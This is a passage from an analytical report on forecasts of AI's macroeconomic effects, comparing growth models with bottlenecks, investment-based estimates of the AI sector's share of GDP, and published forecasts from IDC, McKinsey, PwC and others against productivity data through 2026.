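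As AI makes some things cheaper and their share of spending falls, further progress in producing them adds less to the growth of the whole economy. Suppose half of all spending goes on things that AI can improve and half on things it can't. If the first half becomes 90 percent cheaper and the elasticity is 0.5, its share of spending drops from 50 to 24 percent. Productivity growth of 10 percent a year in that part of the economy added 5 percentage points to overall growth before the price drop, but adds only 2.4 afterward.

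### Models with bottlenecks

Aghion, Jones and Jones built the standard model of this process in 2019. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, present it in a simple form. Output requires a range of tasks, of which machines can do a fraction b and only people can do the rest. With capital K, labour L and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

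When the elasticity is below one, ρ is negative, and piling up capital can't raise output beyond a limit:

Y = L / (1 − b)^(1/(1−σ))

Automation raises that limit by letting people concentrate on fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of the remaining human tasks quadruples the limit, but automating 1 percent of them each year raises it by only about 2 percent a year. Automation can therefore continue for a very long time without growth accelerating, which is roughly what happened in the twentieth century.

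Jones and Tonetti call the remaining human tasks "weak links", and begin with an extreme case. If a set of tasks earns a share s of GDP and machines become infinitely good at them, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. The software industry's share of GDP would fall to zero, because nobody would be paying for software.

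Cognitive labour earns about a third of GDP, and at an elasticity of 0.3, making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by a little under a fifth. That figure is too low as a forecast because it leaves the replaced workers idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour available there, GDP would rise by nearly 50 percent under the same production function. With an elasticity of 0.75 instead of 0.3, output would more than triple even if the workers stayed idle.

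In the full model, automation speeds up research, which produces better machines that automate more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run it with two settings. In one, machines' productivity rises 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it has in American business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in all business | Machines improve as in computing |
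|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person compared with steady 2 percent growth | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes in the distant future | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

These figures are from the March 2026 version, and the estimates are still changing. The abstract of the February version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave gains of 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060 for the slower case. By May, slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) showed growth of 13 percent in 2040 for the fast case.

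The historical estimate behind the slow case is fragile. Jones and Tonetti had no data on which tasks American businesses automated in each decade, so they used estimates from ChatGPT's research tool. Halving the estimated rate of automation reduces the minimum gap between machines' and people's progress from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The fast case starts with growth of more than 4 percent a year in the 2020s, about twice the American economy's actual rate, so its dates are probably too early even if the mechanism is right.

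### The case for explosive growth

Trammell and Korinek begin with the opposite assumption, that capital becomes a good enough substitute for labour to expand output by itself. In the simplest case,

Y = AK + BL

where A is the output of one unit of machinery and B that of one worker. Machines can now build more machines without waiting for people. Even if A never improves, output grows exponentially as long as people reinvest part of it, and if A keeps rising, growth itself accelerates. Labour's share of income falls towards zero.

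Land and minerals wouldn't necessarily prevent rapid growth, because they earn less than 5 percent of world income. If their share stayed at 5 percent and machines earned the rest, long-run output growth would equal growth in total factor productivity (TFP) divided by 0.05. With capital's present share of about a third, the divisor is 0.67. TFP growth of 1 percent a year would thus support output growth of 20 percent a year instead of 1.5, though the economy would need time to build up the capital. Growth would still stop eventually if an essential resource couldn't be made to support more output as machines multiplied.

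Automating research alone has less certain effects. More researchers produce more ideas, but new ideas also get harder to find. When machines do the research, growth can explode only if the first effect is stronger than the second. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that, for the whole economy, the first effect is only a third as strong as the second. In semiconductors the first effect appears to be about five times as strong as the second, and in AI software it is also stronger.

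*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects such sectors in a network, so that better software speeds up research on chips and vice versa. Higher output also funds more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

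The case for explosive AI progress is weakest on how much research can happen in parallel. A million AI researchers still have to wait for one experiment's results before designing the next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the usual test for an explosion is whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. The historical data for this test come from research teams that grew gradually, so they are poor evidence of what would happen if the number of researchers multiplied overnight.

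According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a model by Farboodi, Koh and Xia at MIT assumes that work on a task produces data for automating it, and that some of this data also helps automate similar tasks. Bottlenecks attract workers and spending, which protects wages at first but also generates the data that eventually automates the bottleneck. Bottlenecks therefore help bring about the acceleration, whereas Jones and Tonetti find that they slow it. The result requires more data to keep reducing errors without limit, but Windfall Trust points out that the standard scaling law for AI models includes a level of error that more data can't remove. Many jobs also leave few usable records.

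### The premise that separates the two sides

Some models of explosive growth include weak links, meaning that tasks machines can't do hold back output. *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, does this by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) is therefore only partly right to attribute the disagreement between the two groups largely to economists' belief in weak links.

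*GATE* calculates how much computing power a given investment buys, adjusted for better chips and algorithms. More computing for training raises the fraction of tasks AI can do, and more computing for running models adds "digital workers" to those tasks. Part of the extra output funds further investment, which costs more if firms try to expand too quickly. Its crucial assumption is that enough computing eventually automates every task, so that society can add labour by building more computers and remove the last bottleneck.

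The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether, and how soon, machines will be able to do the last essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably do some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming an elderly patient with dementia. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent would raise output less than fourfold at the elasticity they use. Growth would then settle at the rate at which people themselves improve. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that match all of them could also do any new task that people might move to. Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's argument in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) but expects automation to come sooner. He therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's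 fast case.

For 2040, this disagreement is mostly about robots and work that depends on trust or physical presence, since AI is already advancing quickly in computer work. If even a few essential tasks still need people in 2040, AI's abilities could grow very rapidly while GDP grows moderately.

The AI sector's share differs even more between the two outcomes. If bottlenecks last, AI becomes cheap and generates little income, while scarce human work generates a lot. With full automation, machines generate nearly all income, and the sector's share depends mainly on whether statisticians count robots and automated factories as part of the sector.

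### What AI firms' investment plans imply

A forecaster can use the largest investors' spending to infer what they expect from AI, rather than predict directly what AI will do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the paper puts it at $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. The 2027 figure is the paper's own estimate, because none of the firms had given formal guidance for that year.

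The model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. In each, output depends on capital and productivity, and capital earns a third of the income. Firms invest until another dollar of capital just earns its required return, so a sector's most profitable capital stock rises in proportion to its productivity. The size of the investment surge can therefore be used to infer how much firms believe productivity has risen.

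The arithmetic is short. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that spending in 2022 only replaced what wore out. The capital stock was then 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. Let m be the multiple by which productivity, and hence the desired stock, has risen. In the first year, firms replace $155 billion of worn-out equipment and add 620(m − 1). In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total spending for 2024–27 is $2,452 billion, so

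155 + 620(m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620m = 2,452

which gives m = 2.7. Wachter and Wachter call this jump a productivity boom. They then suppose that a further boom of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI sector output, $ trillion a year | AI share of GDP | GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | | | 0.7 | 3.1% | |
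| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.0 | 8.0% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 5.5 | 19.0% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 14.8 | 38.7% | 58% |

The last scenario has finite output, despite its name. The table uses US GDP, but the five firms build data centres and sell services worldwide. Dividing the same output by world GDP, taken as $118 trillion plus the gain from AI, gives shares of about 1.7, 4.5 and 11 percent. These shares leave out AI firms in China and elsewhere.

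Wachter and Wachter also extend the scenarios beyond 2030, with a 4 percent chance of another boom each year. Starting from the moderate scenario, the expected AI share in 2040 is about 13.5 percent and the expected GDP gain is about 14 percent. A few extremely high-growth paths pull up these averages. On about two thirds of paths, no further boom occurs by 2040 and the share stays at 8 percent. The model also assumes that the rest of the economy stays at its original size. If the rest of the economy instead grew by 2 percent a year from 2022, the expected AI share in 2040 would be about 10 percent.

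The 4 percent annual chance of a boom comes from share prices. In May 2026, American dividends were so low relative to prices that investors seemed to expect real dividends to grow about 7 percent a year. The AI sector would grow that fast if booms had a 4 percent chance of happening each year. This calculation treats the growth expected of the whole stock market as growth of the AI sector. Dividends are also low partly because companies return cash by buying back shares.

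### How much the results depend on prices and the starting share

The second and third scenarios don't account for falling prices. The model adds AI output to other output at a fixed relative price, so a boom that multiplies AI output by 2.7 also multiplies the sector's revenue by 2.7. This problem affects the moderate scenario less, because a firm planning a data centre has presumably allowed for price cuts in the revenue it expects. No firm's spending figures include the further booms. The table shows their effect recalculated with falling prices and the same increases in output.

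| Elasticity between AI and other output | No further boom | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 11% | 14% |
| Fixed relative price, as in the paper | 8% | 19% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that AI and physical production may be complements, and say their uncertainty about further booms captures this possibility. It does so only loosely, because if the elasticity were below one, a boom would shrink the sector, and no path in their model allows that.

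The starting share of 3.1 percent is also doubtful. It is well above Korinek and McKelvey's 0.8 percent for 2025, partly because it counts all of the five firms' 2022 investment as AI, including Amazon's warehouses. It also rests on the assumption that capital earns only a third of the sector's income, as in the rest of the economy. Data centres employ few people, so capital's share is probably much higher. If capital's share were two thirds, the same equipment would imply half as much output, and the moderate scenario would end at about 4 percent of GDP instead of 8.

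### Do firms invest rationally?

The estimate depends on the assumption that AI firms, taken together, are not wasting their money. The investment figures reflect what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. In the late 1990s, for example, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers wanted. Wachter and Wachter accept in their slides that if managers are too optimistic, the estimated boom is an upper limit and the spending would be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

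If each firm expects to win most of the market, their combined investment can exceed what the market will support, even if no firm is being foolish. Wachter and Wachter test this by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. Even then, the implied boom ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This addresses the objection that the firms have simply counted the same customers several times, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that most of them will fail, which would leave less of the capital in use and raise GDP by less.

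Some biases make the implied boom too small. The total leaves out xAI and the smaller companies that rent out AI computing. Most of the spending also comes late in the period, when less of it goes on replacing worn-out equipment. Allowing for that raises the implied boom to between 3.4 and 5.0. But firms may be building now for advances they expect later, which would make the boom so far smaller.

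Windfall Trust considers the moderate scenario the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as tail cases. Wachter and Wachter give those two a combined probability of 75 percent, but only because they assign each further boom a 50 percent chance to represent maximum uncertainty. That assumption is not evidence that the booms will come, so the investment data support only the moderate scenario. That scenario requires about $2 trillion of AI output a year, about eight times Korinek and McKelvey's figure for AI GDP in 2025. Reaching that level by 2030 would take growth of about 52 percent a year, which is fast but far below the recent 145 percent.

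### Who captures the gains

The investment model assumes that AI firms earn only the normal return on their capital. *GATE* has an imaginary planner make all the decisions, so it can forecast output but not AI companies' profits. Forecasting the sector's share requires an assumption about competition.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the clearest threat to AI revenue. Many hosting companies can offer the same model, so its price falls towards the cost of computing, and developers of rival models can't charge much more unless theirs are clearly better. Value added then shifts from developers to data centres and chipmakers. If a bank runs an open model on its own computers, some of the value added appears in the bank's accounts instead of the AI sector's.

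Market power usually raises AI companies' profits, but its effect on the sector's share of GDP again depends on the elasticity of demand. Suppose the sector has revenue of 100 under competition and then raises its prices by 50 percent. Revenue rises to about 122 if the elasticity is 0.5, but falls to about 82 if it is 1.5, because customers buy much less. Even at 1.5, value added can rise if the sector is defined narrowly to include only AI developers. If they had spent 60 of their 100 on rented computing and other inputs, lower sales would reduce that spending to 33, and value added would rise from 40 to 49. A wider sector that includes the data centres and chipmakers buys much less from outside, perhaps 10 of the 100, so its value added would fall from 90 to 76.

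A monopolist also tends to add less capacity for a given boom than competing firms would, so under monopoly Wachter and Wachter's figures would imply an even larger boom. But monopolies may not last. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that earn monopoly profits from an invention until someone else improves on it. In the model, AI makes inventing easier for everyone, so each monopoly ends sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, companies may respond by choosing smaller and safer projects.

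Returns go to whatever remains scarce, as Jones argues about weak links in general. Within AI, that might be chips or electricity for a few years, even if models become cheap. An AI sector that includes chipmakers would then keep a larger share of GDP than one limited to model developers, until new factories caught up with demand.

The greatest danger to the sector's revenue is a glut of computing capacity. Once a company has bought its chips, it gains from running them at any price that covers electricity and staff. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that electricity and staff cost American data centres about $12 billion in 2025, while the computing was worth $219 billion. If the five firms build more capacity than customers want, prices could fall very far before anyone switches the machines off. Users would still get the productivity gains, but the AI sector's share of GDP would be well below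 the 8 percent its investors appear to expect.

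## Comparing published forecasts and testing them against results

The 8 percent that AI's largest investors appear to expect is a share of American GDP around 2030, while the WTO's 12 percent is an increase in world GDP by 2040. Other forecasters publish dollar totals that cover several years. A reader has to settle seven points about each figure before comparing them.

1. Quantity. It may be a sector share, a GDP uplift, revenue or a looser "value".
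2. Boundary. Some forecasts cover only generative AI, while others include machine vision and older kinds of automation.
3. Region. It is usually the United States or the world.
4. Year. The starting year matters as much as the end year, and some estimates have neither.
5. Prices. PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), the technical report behind its 2017 forecast, uses 2016 prices and market exchange rates.
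6. Baseline. Forecasters may compare with a world without any AI, with one where AI stays as it is, or with nothing.
7. Annual or cumulative. Dollar amounts may be for one year or several.

Expressing each uplift as extra growth a year then makes a ten-year forecast comparable with a 15-year one.

### IDC's $22.3 trillion

IDC, a market research firm that advises technology companies, publishes a forecast that needs nearly all of these checks. IDC (2025) projected that investment in AI would have a cumulative impact of $22.3 trillion on the world economy by 2030, "representing approximately 3.7%" of world GDP. The two numbers can't measure the same thing, because $22.3 trillion is 19 percent of world GDP in 2025. The previous edition, IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Will Contribute $19.9 Trillion to the Global Economy through 2030* (2024), is clearer because it gives $19.9 trillion as the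 total for all years and 3.5 percent as the figure for 2030 alone.

If the 3.7 percent is also for 2030, AI's impact that year would be about $5.6 trillion in current prices, since the IMF's projections imply world GDP of about $151 trillion.

That is still not a GDP uplift. IDC adds up three kinds of effect:

- The direct effect is the revenue of companies that sell AI products and services to businesses.
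- The indirect effect has two parts. The backward part is revenue in the industries that supply AI companies, and the forward part is what AI's business users gain in productivity and sales.
- The induced effect comes from households that earn more because of all this and spend part of it.

Adding the direct, backward and forward effects together risks counting the same money several times. In the invented economy with an AI firm and a bank, the AI firm earns 20 and pays 10 of that to its electricity supplier, and the bank's revenue rises by 60. These effects add up to 90, but GDP rises by only 50. The bank's 60 includes the 20 it pays for AI, and that 20 includes the 10 for electricity. Removing this double counting leaves 60, and GDP rises by 10 less than that because households would otherwise have bought the electricity. IDC describes its direct and backward effects as revenues, so its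 total probably contains this overlap.

The induced effect has a different weakness. When an AI engineer spends her pay in a restaurant, output rises only if the restaurant's extra staff would otherwise have been idle. Over several years, most of them would have found other work. IDC also doesn't mention subtracting what AI displaces. A firm that moves its budget from ordinary software to AI adds to IDC's total, even if the AI is useless.

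The forecast implies a rough share of world GDP for the AI sector itself. IDC expects each new dollar spent on AI to generate another $4.90 elsewhere. If that ratio holds on average, AI companies' own revenue is 1/5.9 of the $5.6 trillion, or $0.95 trillion, equal to 0.6 percent of world GDP. Counting only value added, at the British ratio of 49 pence per pound of revenue, the sector's share would be about 0.3 percent.

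The latest edition, IDC's *The $22.5 Trillion AI Opportunity* (2026), gives a slightly higher total than the previous one, but it covers 2025 to 2031, while the earlier forecast ended in 2030. At the new edition's growth rate of 35.6 percent a year, the impact in 2031 would be $6.7 trillion, leaving $15.8 trillion for the years to 2030. That is nearly 30 percent below the previous edition's total if both start in 2025, though IDC gives no starting year for the earlier one. The new edition also gives a range of $18.1 trillion to $24.5 trillion, which extends further below the central figure than above it.

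### McKinsey's $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion

In *How generative AI could add trillions to the global economy* (2023), Yee, Chui and colleagues at McKinsey estimated that 63 uses of generative AI, such as answering customers and drafting code, could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. About three quarters of that value comes from customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. The total roughly doubles if firms also build generative AI into other software.

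The estimate is the annual value the uses would have if firms adopted them fully. It doesn't need to be divided by a number of years, but it isn't tied to a date. A picture caption on the World Economic Forum's version of the article adds "by 2040", which is not part of the estimate.

World GDP was about $100 trillion when McKinsey made the estimate, so the range is 2.6 to 4.4 percent of GDP. These percentages are a better guide to 2040 than the original dollar amounts, because the value of the uses would grow along with the economy and its prices. If nominal GDP keeps growing by 5 percent a year, it will be about $246 trillion in 2040, and dividing the original dollar amounts by that figure would understate the share at 1.1 to 1.8 percent.

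They may still overstate the uplift. If better marketing helps a shoe company take customers from its rivals, the company gains but GDP hardly changes. McKinsey's separate productivity estimate is easier to use in a GDP forecast because it accounts for the speed of adoption and what workers do with the time they save. In that estimate, generative AI adds 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year to labour productivity through 2040, which compounds to between 2 and 11 percent over 17 years.

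Yee and colleagues also state that generative AI would increase the impact of all AI by 15 to 40 percent. This implies that other kinds of AI could be worth roughly $11 trillion to $17 trillion a year, or more than a tenth of world GDP. Those kinds were available well before 2023, yet economists have found nothing close to that amount in the national accounts, which shows how far an estimate of potential can be from measured effects.

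### The main forecasts compared

The last column of the table uses an assumed baseline growth rate of 2.5 percent a year where the forecaster gives none. Acemoglu's figure includes an allowance for extra capital.

| Forecast | Published figure | Region and period | Compared with | Extra GDP growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP up by at most 0.66% | United States, ten years | No AI gains | About 0.1 |
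| Cerutti and colleagues (IMF) | 1.3% to nearly 4% | World, ten years | Model run without AI | 0.1–0.4 |
| Yee and colleagues (McKinsey) | $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | World, no date | No generative AI | 0.2–0.3, if reached in 2040 |
| WTO | 12–13% | World, 2025–40 | Model run without AI | 0.8 |
| PwC, 2025 | 1, 8 or 15 points | World, 2023–35 | Projection with a fifth of growth removed | 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0 |
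| PwC, 2017 | Up to 14% | World, 2016–30 | Past trends, including earlier AI | Up to 1.0 |
| Goldman Sachs | Up to 15% | World, no date | No AI | 1.4, if reached in ten years |
| IDC, 2025 | $22.3 trillion, 3.7% of GDP | World, to 2030 | Nothing | No valid conversion |

The headline figures of the WTO, PwC and Goldman Sachs all fall between 12 and 15 percent, but when they are converted to growth rates, the highest is nearly twice the lowest. Some differences remain in the table. For example, PwC's 2017 baseline includes the AI that firms already had, so its 14 percent measures a narrower effect than a comparison with a world without AI would.

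Fewer forecasts give a share for AI alone. The WTO's model puts AI services at about 2 percent of world output in 2040, and Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario puts the five largest investors' AI output at about 1.7 percent of world GDP around 2030. McKinsey's range of 10 to 16 percent for 2040 covers AI and 17 other industries.

### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the American economy under different assumptions about AI. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished it. The researchers had hoped to include a group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two of the 69 economists came from that group.

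Respondents considered three descriptions of AI in 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

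The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how widely people use it. On average, economists gave them probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming the rapid one.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
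| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Government and private forecasters typically expect annual GDP growth of about 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. The economists' figures put American GDP in 2040 about 13 percent higher in the rapid scenario than in their main forecast. They are very unsure of this, and their median range for annual growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress runs from 1 to 7 percent.

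Economists who expected little from AI mostly pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population, trade conflicts, and shortages of energy and chips. The survey page prominently displayed past growth, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled answers towards past rates.

The researchers split the variance of the forecasts into parts to find out what the economists disagreed about. For growth in 2025–29, disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 0.3 percent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounts for 16.1 percent. Almost all of the rest comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

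Economists expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher with rapid AI progress than without it, which helps explain the 0.3 percent. Two economists who differ by 10 percentage points on the chance of rapid progress therefore differ by about 0.1 points in their growth forecasts. Among people who thought rapid progress would bring growth of 30 percent, the same disagreement would produce a much larger gap between forecasts. The scenarios may also hide some disagreement about AI, since two people who both imagine "rapid" progress can have quite different AI systems in mind.

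The answers date from October 2025 to February 2026, before most of 2026's advances in AI. Another panel, surveyed in February 2026, already gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were much the same. If economists raised their probability of rapid progress from 14 to 40 percent and changed nothing else, their average growth forecast would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point. For it to rise much further, newer AI systems would have to change economists' views of AI's economic effects.

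### PwC's 2017 forecast

PwC's claim that AI could raise world GDP by up to 14 percent in 2030 is old enough to test in part. The press quickly dropped the "up to". For example, Chainey wrote in *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030* that GDP "will be 14% higher".

PwC expected world GDP to grow from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030 without further AI, and to almost $130 trillion with it. These figures are in 2016 dollars, so comparing them with GDP in current dollars would wrongly make the forecast look like a success already. In current dollars, world GDP was $118 trillion in 2025, and the IMF projects that it will be well past $130 trillion by 2030.

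PwC's forecast implies average real growth of 4.0 percent a year with AI and 3.0 percent without it. PwC assumed that adoption would speed up around 2021 or 2022, so growth should by now be above 4 percent. Actual growth at market exchange rates was about 2.9 percent in 2025. Kurtenbach reports that the IMF forecasts growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, down from 3.5 percent in 2025, measured at purchasing power parity, which gives higher figures. The world economy is therefore growing no faster than PwC expected it to grow without new AI.

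This counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it, because nobody can observe what GDP would have been without AI. Suppose world GDP in 2030 turns out to be $110 trillion in 2016 prices. If the pandemic, wars and trade barriers would have held it to $96.5 trillion without AI, then AI raised it by 14 percent and PwC was right. If it would have been $108 trillion anyway, AI raised it by only 2 percent. PwC calls its result the size of a "prize" rather than a growth forecast, and states that it holds only if everything else goes as expected, so almost no GDP figure could refute it.

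Parts of the PwC forecast are easier to check. The firm expected AI's productivity effect in North America to peak around 2025 and put it at 6.7 percent of GDP in 2030, so the effect should have reached at least that level by now. Spread over 2017–25, this would take about 0.8 points of extra growth a year. American labour productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, which would leave 1.4 percent a year for everything else. That is low but possible, so the aggregate data are inconclusive. The worker survey is more informative. Workers estimated that generative AI saved 2.2 percent of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, about a third of the forecast effect, so machine vision and other older AI would have to supply the rest.

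PwC's inputs are another reason to expect its forecast to be too high. It estimated how much automation raises productivity in each industry and region, used the estimates whether or not they were statistically significant, and replaced negative ones with zero. Even if automation had no effect anywhere, about half of the estimates would be positive by chance, so replacing the negative ones with zero would produce a positive average. China accounts for $7.0 trillion of the $15.7 trillion total, but PwC had no automation data for China and used South Korea's. More than half of the gain in 2030 comes from better and more personalised products, and PwC's economists used their judgement to set the figures for quality.

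PwC tested some of its assumptions. Delaying adoption by ten years lowered the gain to 9.8 percent, and cutting the value of quality improvements by 35 percent lowered it to 13.3 percent. PwC kept its productivity estimates unchanged in these tests, so the gain could be lower than 9.8 percent.

### American productivity to late 2026

American output per hour is the aggregate figure most likely to show an early effect of AI, because the United States uses AI heavily and publishes quarterly data. It rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The average for 2025 was also 2.1 percent, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which reprints the official release, so growth did not speed up in 2026. Growth is faster than in 1974–95 but well below the 3.06 percent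 a year of the computer boom.

Quarterly productivity figures can look very different. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports annualised growth of 3.6 percent for that quarter, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. A year earlier the rate was 5.2 percent, and it fell to 1.8 percent in the following quarter. Revisions are also large. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* shows that the 1.8 percent was first reported as 2.8 percent. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That change and a new quarter of data raised average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

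A simple calculation shows how long a fair test takes. Suppose annual productivity growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation s, and AI adds x points to the trend. The average over n years has a standard error of s/√n, so the effect reaches twice the standard error after

n = (2s / x)² years

With s at 1.2 points, an effect of 1.2 points a year would be detectable after four years, one of 0.8 points after nine, and Acemoglu's 0.1 points after 576. These figures assume that economists know what the trend would have been without AI. Aggregate data can therefore confirm or rule out a large effect within a decade, but cannot confirm one as small as Acemoglu's in that time.

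The gap between industries exposed to AI and those that are not can partly substitute for the missing baseline, because oil prices and interest rates affect both groups roughly alike. The contrast between manufacturing and the rest of the economy in the third quarter is consistent with an AI effect in office work, but a single quarter is far too little evidence to establish one.

### Observations that would favour low or high forecasts

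Karger and colleagues also asked about several other measures, and the economists' median answers supply thresholds for 2030.

| Measure, United States | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–29 average | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.3% (IMF forecast for 2026) |
| Labour productivity growth, five-year average | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.1% (year to third quarter of 2026) |
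| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 24.2% | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| AI's share of electricity use | 2.3% | 7.4% | About 1% (2024) |
| Labour force participation | 61.5% | 59.3% | 62% (February 2026) |

Assisted hours are the most useful measure for now because AI affects them directly. At the recent pace, they would pass the economists' value for slow progress within about a year. High use wouldn't guarantee high output, so the gain per assisted hour should be tracked too. If that gain stays near 35 percent while use spreads, the middle forecasts look reasonable. If it falls towards 15 percent as people use AI for less suitable tasks, that would favour Acemoglu's forecast.

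Even in 2030, the share of work hours assisted by AI will be a poor guide to 2040. Adoption curves fitted to growth so far, with ceilings of 20, 40 and 80 percent of work hours, reach 14, 16 and 18 percent in 2030, and survey error could easily hide such differences. By 2035 the same curves reach 19, 31 and 46 percent. If the gain per assisted hour stays at 35 percent, a share below 20 percent in 2035 would suggest an uplift of about 7 percent in 2040, and a share above 45 percent would suggest more than 20 percent.

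AI revenue in current dollars is the main indicator to watch for the sector share. Growth of about 26 percent a year would fit the WTO's 2 percent share, while Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario requires roughly twice that rate until 2030. If use keeps rising while revenue levels off, prices are falling too fast for the sector's share to grow, regardless of what happens to the uplift.

Labour's share of income is a less reliable signal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 52.9 percent of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Economists in the survey expected it to fall by 3.5 points by 2030 with rapid progress and by half a point with slow progress. But their 2025 baseline was 55.5 percent, apparently from a different series, so only the changes are comparable. Inflation can also lower labour's share if prices rise before wages do,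 and real hourly pay fell at an annual rate of 3.1 percent that quarter.

### Who publishes the forecasts

Many of the largest figures come from organisations that earn money when businesses invest in AI. PwC writes in its technical report that it uses the research to help clients stay ahead of their competitors. Two of the McKinsey article's five authors lead QuantumBlack, the firm's AI business. IDC follows its $22.5 trillion figure with advice to technology vendors on capturing revenue, and warns that companies that wait for certainty may miss their chance. IDC also reports that fear of missing out drives part of business spending on AI. It counts AI spending towards AI's economic impact, so if companies bought AI out of fear after reading the forecast, their spending would help make the forecast come true.

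AI companies have an even more direct interest in large forecasts, which help them raise money for data centres. Banks such as Goldman Sachs earn fees when AI companies raise this money.

A forecaster's interests alone are poor evidence that an estimate is wrong. Merali, an academic, has one of the highest estimates, and Anthropic published the correction that halved its own estimate. Researchers outside business also have sponsors and missions. Karger and colleagues had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The WTO exists to promote trade, and in its simulations trade grows by a third.

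These interests show more clearly in how forecasts are presented than in how they are calculated. Cumulative totals, "up to" figures and gross revenues all make a forecast look larger without making any number false. Publishers also seldom revisit their old forecasts. PwC's 2025 forecast has a new model, baseline and end year, and IDC moved its end year from 2030 to 2031, so neither new forecast is easy to compare with the previous one. Karger and colleagues intend to compare their respondents' answers with actual outcomes, which they can do because each question specified a published statistic and a date.
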